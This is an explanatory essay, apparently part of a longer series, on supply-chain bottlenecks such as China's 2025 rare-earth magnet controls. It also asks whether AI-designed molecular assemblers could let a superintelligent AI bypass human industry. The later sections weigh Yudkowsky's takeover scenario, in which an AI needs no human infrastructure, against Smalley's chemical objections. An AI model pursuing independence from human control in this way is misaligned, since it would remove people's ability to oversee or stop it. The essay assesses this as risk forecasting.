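China's 2025 export controls on rare earths are a good test of how long it takes to replace a missing part. Strong, light motors use magnets containing rare-earth metals, and China makes about 90% of these magnets. Many contain a little dysprosium, a rare earth that keeps them magnetic when the motor gets hot. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences for exports of dysprosium, six other rare earths and magnets that contain them.

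By May, China's magnet exports had fallen about three-quarters from a year earlier. Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan. Musk said the controls had affected Tesla's Optimus robot, which uses the magnets in its arms.

Exports had recovered by August, mainly because China granted more licences after talks with the United States. Buyers had got through the worst months on existing stocks and approved shipments, and few had found a replacement. In October China announced much broader controls, then suspended them for a year in November while keeping the April rules.

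New sources are taking years to develop. The Australian company Lynas produced its first separated dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025, but only in small amounts. In July the US Department of Defense agreed to support a large new magnet factory, due to start production in 2028. Japan has been trying to find other suppliers since China restricted its supplies in 2010. It took more than a decade to reduce the Chinese share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%, though it might have moved faster if China hadn't resumed sales.

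Binder is probably right about the geology of rare earths, which is what his analysis covers. Ore is plentiful, but it contains so little dysprosium that producers would have to process 50 to 100 times the weight of the dysprosium they wanted. A rich automated economy could do that and throw the rest away. It would still need refineries and magnet factories, which China's customers lacked in 2025.

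He also points to substitutes. Some electric cars already have motors without permanent magnets, and ferrite magnets contain no rare earths. But ferrite magnets store about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets, so a motor that uses them has to be bigger and heavier. The extra size and weight are acceptable in a pump bolted to a factory floor, but much less so in a robot's wrist. Engineers would also have to redesign and test each product, which takes time even when the substitute is well known.

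Stockpiles would help, because the amounts are small. If a robot contained three kilograms of magnets and 2 to 4% of that was dysprosium, ten million robots would need only 600 to 1,200 tonnes. But if use doubles every year, a stock equal to ten years of today's use lasts only three years. By then, a new industry would need to be operating on a large scale.

Building extra capacity early, as Binder suggests for chips, can help if companies know which part will run short and act on it. Before April 2025, carmakers had good reason to know that magnets could run short, because Japan had faced the same problem in 2010, but most carmakers still relied on China for them.

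How serious such shortages are depends on which countries the industry can draw on. China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets and solar panels but can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which the United States and its allies can buy, though they depend on China for magnets. An industry that drew on both sides would have very few vitamin parts. If the two sides cut each other off, each would have to spend years learning to make what the other already makes.

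## Whether biology or molecular machines offer a shortcut

Living things can reproduce without suppliers of parts such as magnets or bearings. An alga uses carbon dioxide, water, sunlight and a few minerals to make a complete copy of itself, including all the machinery that did the copying. Some takeoff scenarios rely on this kind of production, with a very capable AI designing molecules that assemble into tiny machines, which then build everything else.

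The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", devices that position reactive molecules exactly so that they bond where the designer wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, uses the same idea in *AGI Ruin* (2022).

In outline, the chain has four stages. First, the AI designs molecules, probably proteins, that fold up and fit together. Second, a laboratory makes them. Third, they assemble into a crude machine that can position other molecules. Fourth, that machine builds a better one from stronger materials, and the process repeats until the machines can make large objects and copies of themselves.

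In an exchange of letters presented in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler describes a similar progression, ending in a desktop-sized factory with computers and conveyors but no living cells. He expected people to build it through a long, coordinated engineering programme. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to complete the progression easily and then need no human infrastructure. He calls this a lower bound on what such an AI could do.

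If the last stage worked, it would bypass most of the links that slow the other routes. Carbon from the air could replace much of the metal from mines. Molecular machines would do the work of robots without needing gearboxes or rare-earth magnets, and could make computers without ASML's lithography machines. The AI wouldn't need the know-how of TSMC's technicians, though it would have to discover for itself how to make and use the new machines. The early stages would still depend on existing chips, existing laboratories and experimental results.

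### Reproduction rates as a speed limit

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought make nanotechnology the last stage of their industrial explosion and use living things to estimate how fast it could grow. Bacteria can double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days under ideal conditions. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore take days or weeks as the limit on doubling time.

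They need another basis for limiting how fast production can double, because their learning curves eventually give unbelievably short doubling times. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots, about a billion times as many humanoids as factories had ever made. After that much growth, their middle estimate of the learning curve would give a doubling time of a few hours, and their most aggressive one less than a second.

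Small things reproduce faster partly because they have more surface for their weight, so they can take in materials more quickly. Drexler adds that shrinking a machine's moving parts by a factor of a million lets them repeat their motions a million times as often, so each gram of machinery makes a million times as much.

With doubling times like these, the size of the first machine hardly matters. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and 60 doublings would turn that into a tonne. According to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* on If Anyone Builds It (the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares), Drexler's calculations allow one doubling an hour. At that rate, 60 doublings take two and a half days. They take six months at one doubling every three days, and about seven years at the pace of rats.

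The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity, hold up large structures or carry energy over long distances, as Binder notes in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*. They can't make chips either. If molecular machines could do little more than biology can, AI would have plenty of biomass but would still need fabs to make more of itself.

More advanced nanotechnology might escape these weaknesses, but it would still need energy. Binder calculates that if the machines had to store power overnight and send it across a country, they would take weeks to double, much like his design for quick-to-build solar power. If they did everything on the spot, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. The sunlight a layer collects depends on its area, while the energy needed to build it depends on its volume, so a layer twice as thick takes twice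 as long to collect the energy used to build it. A thin film of cells can therefore grow much faster than anything substantial.

Molecular machines may be able to outperform biology, because evolution can only adjust what already exists, and each small change usually has to be useful straight away. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that proteins hold their folded shape mostly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. They also cite Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, a tiny pressure vessel made of diamond or a similar crystal. On paper, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of real red blood cells, but nobody knows how to make one.

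These are good reasons to think that much better machines than cells are possible, but we can't infer from them how soon anyone could build such machines. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who calculated in 1959 that a bit of information could fit into 100 atoms. Feynman's physics was sound, but more than sixty years later, by their figures, a memory card still holds roughly 6,000 times less in the same volume.

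### Whether assemblers are chemically possible

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers could never work. He thought an assembler could control a reaction only by holding every atom involved with a tiny finger. The fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms would stick to them.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed an assembler with fingers. His assembler would move whole molecules, as an enzyme does, and the atoms in each molecule would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Drexler was right about this, and Smalley then raised a stronger objection.

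Smalley wrote that if assemblers work like enzymes, they need water, so they can't make anything that water would spoil. Biology produces an enormous variety of things, but no silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. An assembler limited to biology's materials could never make a radio or a laser.

Drexler answered that only the early machines would work in liquid. Later ones would hold the reacting molecules in position, which would prevent most unwanted reactions because the wrong molecules would never meet. Chemists can already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by other means, and precise positioning would let them arrange such materials into complex products. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that he had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

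Drexler never gave Smalley a longer list in the letters, although he referred to calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that proteins can make things that aren't protein, such as bone and wood. That is true, but Smalley had already conceded those examples. The doubtful step is going from machines that work in water to machines that work without it, which no living thing has done.

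The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (Bradford, Hutchings and colleagues, 2026) reports "little success" in producing working machines of the kind he imagined. This is weak evidence against him, because few laboratories have tried and he had said that scattered research projects wouldn't be enough.

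People can certainly position single atoms. In 1989 researchers at IBM used the tip of a microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. But those atoms were only resting on very cold metal, and the instrument was vastly larger than what it made. A useful assembler would have to form strong bonds, quickly, with hardly any mistakes. As in a fab, small error rates add up over many steps. If a part takes a million steps to build and one step in 100,000 goes wrong, fewer than one part in 20,000 comes out perfect. (Drexler expected to cope with some errors by adding spare components.)

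### What designers can build in 2026

The design stage has improved most. Much of the work is on binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target and are useful in medicine. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* (2026) reports that before AI methods, usually fewer than 1% of designs worked, and for some targets fewer than 0.01%. Bradford and colleagues report that BindCraft, a newer AI method, succeeds with 10 to 100% of its designs, depending on the target. *SeedProteo* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports success rates of 70 to 80% on two targets.

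Targets unlike anything in the databases are a harder test. *BoltzGen* (2025) reports strong binders for six of nine such targets, with no more than 15 designs made for each. An earlier team might have had to test thousands of designs for each target.

AI still can't reliably predict which of its designs will work. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,766 tested binders in which the software's confidence was a poor guide to success in the laboratory. Results also vary by target. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* reports that short protein fragments designed with BindCraft bound well to two sites but showed no detectable binding to an important target in cancer treatment.

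Progress is slower on designing enzymes than on designing binders, which only have to stick to a molecule. An enzyme has to hold a molecule, change it and let it go, which is much closer to an assembler's job. Designed enzymes usually work slowly at first, so researchers make many variants, keep the best and repeat, as *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* (2025) explains. *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis* (2026) finds that designed enzymes are generally less efficient than natural ones and that design works best for reactions chemists already know very well.

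There are exceptions. *Harnessing Conformational Dynamics and Computational Design to Generate Novel Enzymes* (Kamerlin, 2025) describes an enzyme for a reaction that doesn't occur in nature. By testing very few variants, researchers made it about four times as efficient, which brought it close to the efficiency of natural enzymes. But the reaction, called Kemp elimination, is the field's standard test case, so designers already knew a lot about it. In *Protein engineering* (Ai, Arnold and colleagues, 2026), dozens of specialists write that the field seems to be entering a "golden age" but still count designing useful functions among its major challenges.

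Size is less of a problem. In DNA origami, many short strands of DNA fold one long strand into a chosen shape, and designers can join the shapes into bigger ones. In 2017 a team in Munich made hollow DNA structures up to 450 nanometres wide. Researchers at the University of Washington have designed protein cages that contain up to 960 protein chains and measure nearly 100 nanometres across. Both are far larger than the ribosome, which makes proteins in every cell and is about 25 nanometres wide.

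But most of these structures only hold a shape, while a ribosome reads instructions and builds whatever protein they describe. In 2013 chemists at the University of Manchester made a very simple artificial version, a ring that moved along a molecular track and joined amino acids in order. It took hours to add each amino acid, whereas a bacterial ribosome adds about 20 a second.

A general assembler would have to do what the ribosome does, but with many more kinds of material, and make all its own parts. Even the ribosome can't copy itself without the rest of the cell. Designers can now do much of the first stage for proteins, and laboratories can do the second. The third exists only as demonstrations, and nobody has begun the fourth.

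### How far thinking can replace testing

Cotra treats the biological route as a separate branch in her forecast of when AI could sustain itself without people. She imagines superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce something small, self-replicating and partly biological, perhaps before there are enough robots to run an economy. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee doesn't rule it out, since enough clever AI would probably work something out, but he thinks it might require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Neither gives a number for this route in their conversation. Cotra says they disagree about how quickly AI far cleverer than any person could discover radically new technology.

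How long this would take depends on how many experiments the AI would need. Suppose each of the four stages takes 50 rounds of designing, making and testing, and each round takes a week. All four stages then take nearly four years, even if the AI thinks instantly. If better thinking cuts the 50 rounds to five, they take 20 weeks. Either way, the experiments would delay the assembler but wouldn't limit the pace afterward, because the AI has to invent it only once. If Smalley was right about the chemistry, the AI couldn't build the assembler at all.

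Yudkowsky and Soares's "best guess" is that building molecular machines mostly takes thinking, with few rounds of testing that needn't take very long. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they accept that experiments would become the main source of delay for a fast-thinking AI, but argue that it could find quicker tests, run many at once, or notice that old data already contained the answer. One of their examples is Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915 and astronomers first tested on new data in 1919. Physicists who understood the theory didn't need to wait for that test, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

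The example fits physics, where one short theory covered many observations. Chemists have a different problem because they already have the basic equations but can't solve them exactly for large groups of atoms, so they rely on approximations that sometimes fail. More intelligence would help find better approximations, but learning where they fail would still take experiments.

Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the Human Genome Project, which finished in 13 years instead of 15 because its scientists kept improving their methods. The scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years. The project shows how much faster an experiment can become, but its human researchers needed more than a decade to reach that speed.

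Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that each yes-or-no answer from an experiment can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so at best, 20 perfectly chosen experiments could pick the right design out of a million. If each experiment tests a single design, and a failure gives no information about the others, finding the right one takes about 500,000 tests on average. Real research falls between these extremes, and a cleverer researcher needs a number closer to 20.

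The number of tests needed to design a binder fell from thousands to a dozen or so within a few years, which is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side. He also notes that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he hears this less often since AlphaFold. But the binder programs, like AlphaFold, learned from decades of laboratory measurements. No such measurements exist for machines that build with diamond or metal outside water, because nobody has built such a machine. Yudkowsky says that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would cost too much, so an AI would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere.

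So Cotra seems right not to dismiss this route, at least for the stages that use proteins, where AI has already replaced most of the testing. Lee's estimate of decades looks more plausible for the later stages if research moves at human speed, but nobody has worked out how much of that time a superhuman AI would save. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes starting with one technology, defining it exactly, stating what the AI can do, and estimating how long the technology would take to develop. For assemblers, the most useful technology to choose would be the first machine that can build something water would destroy.
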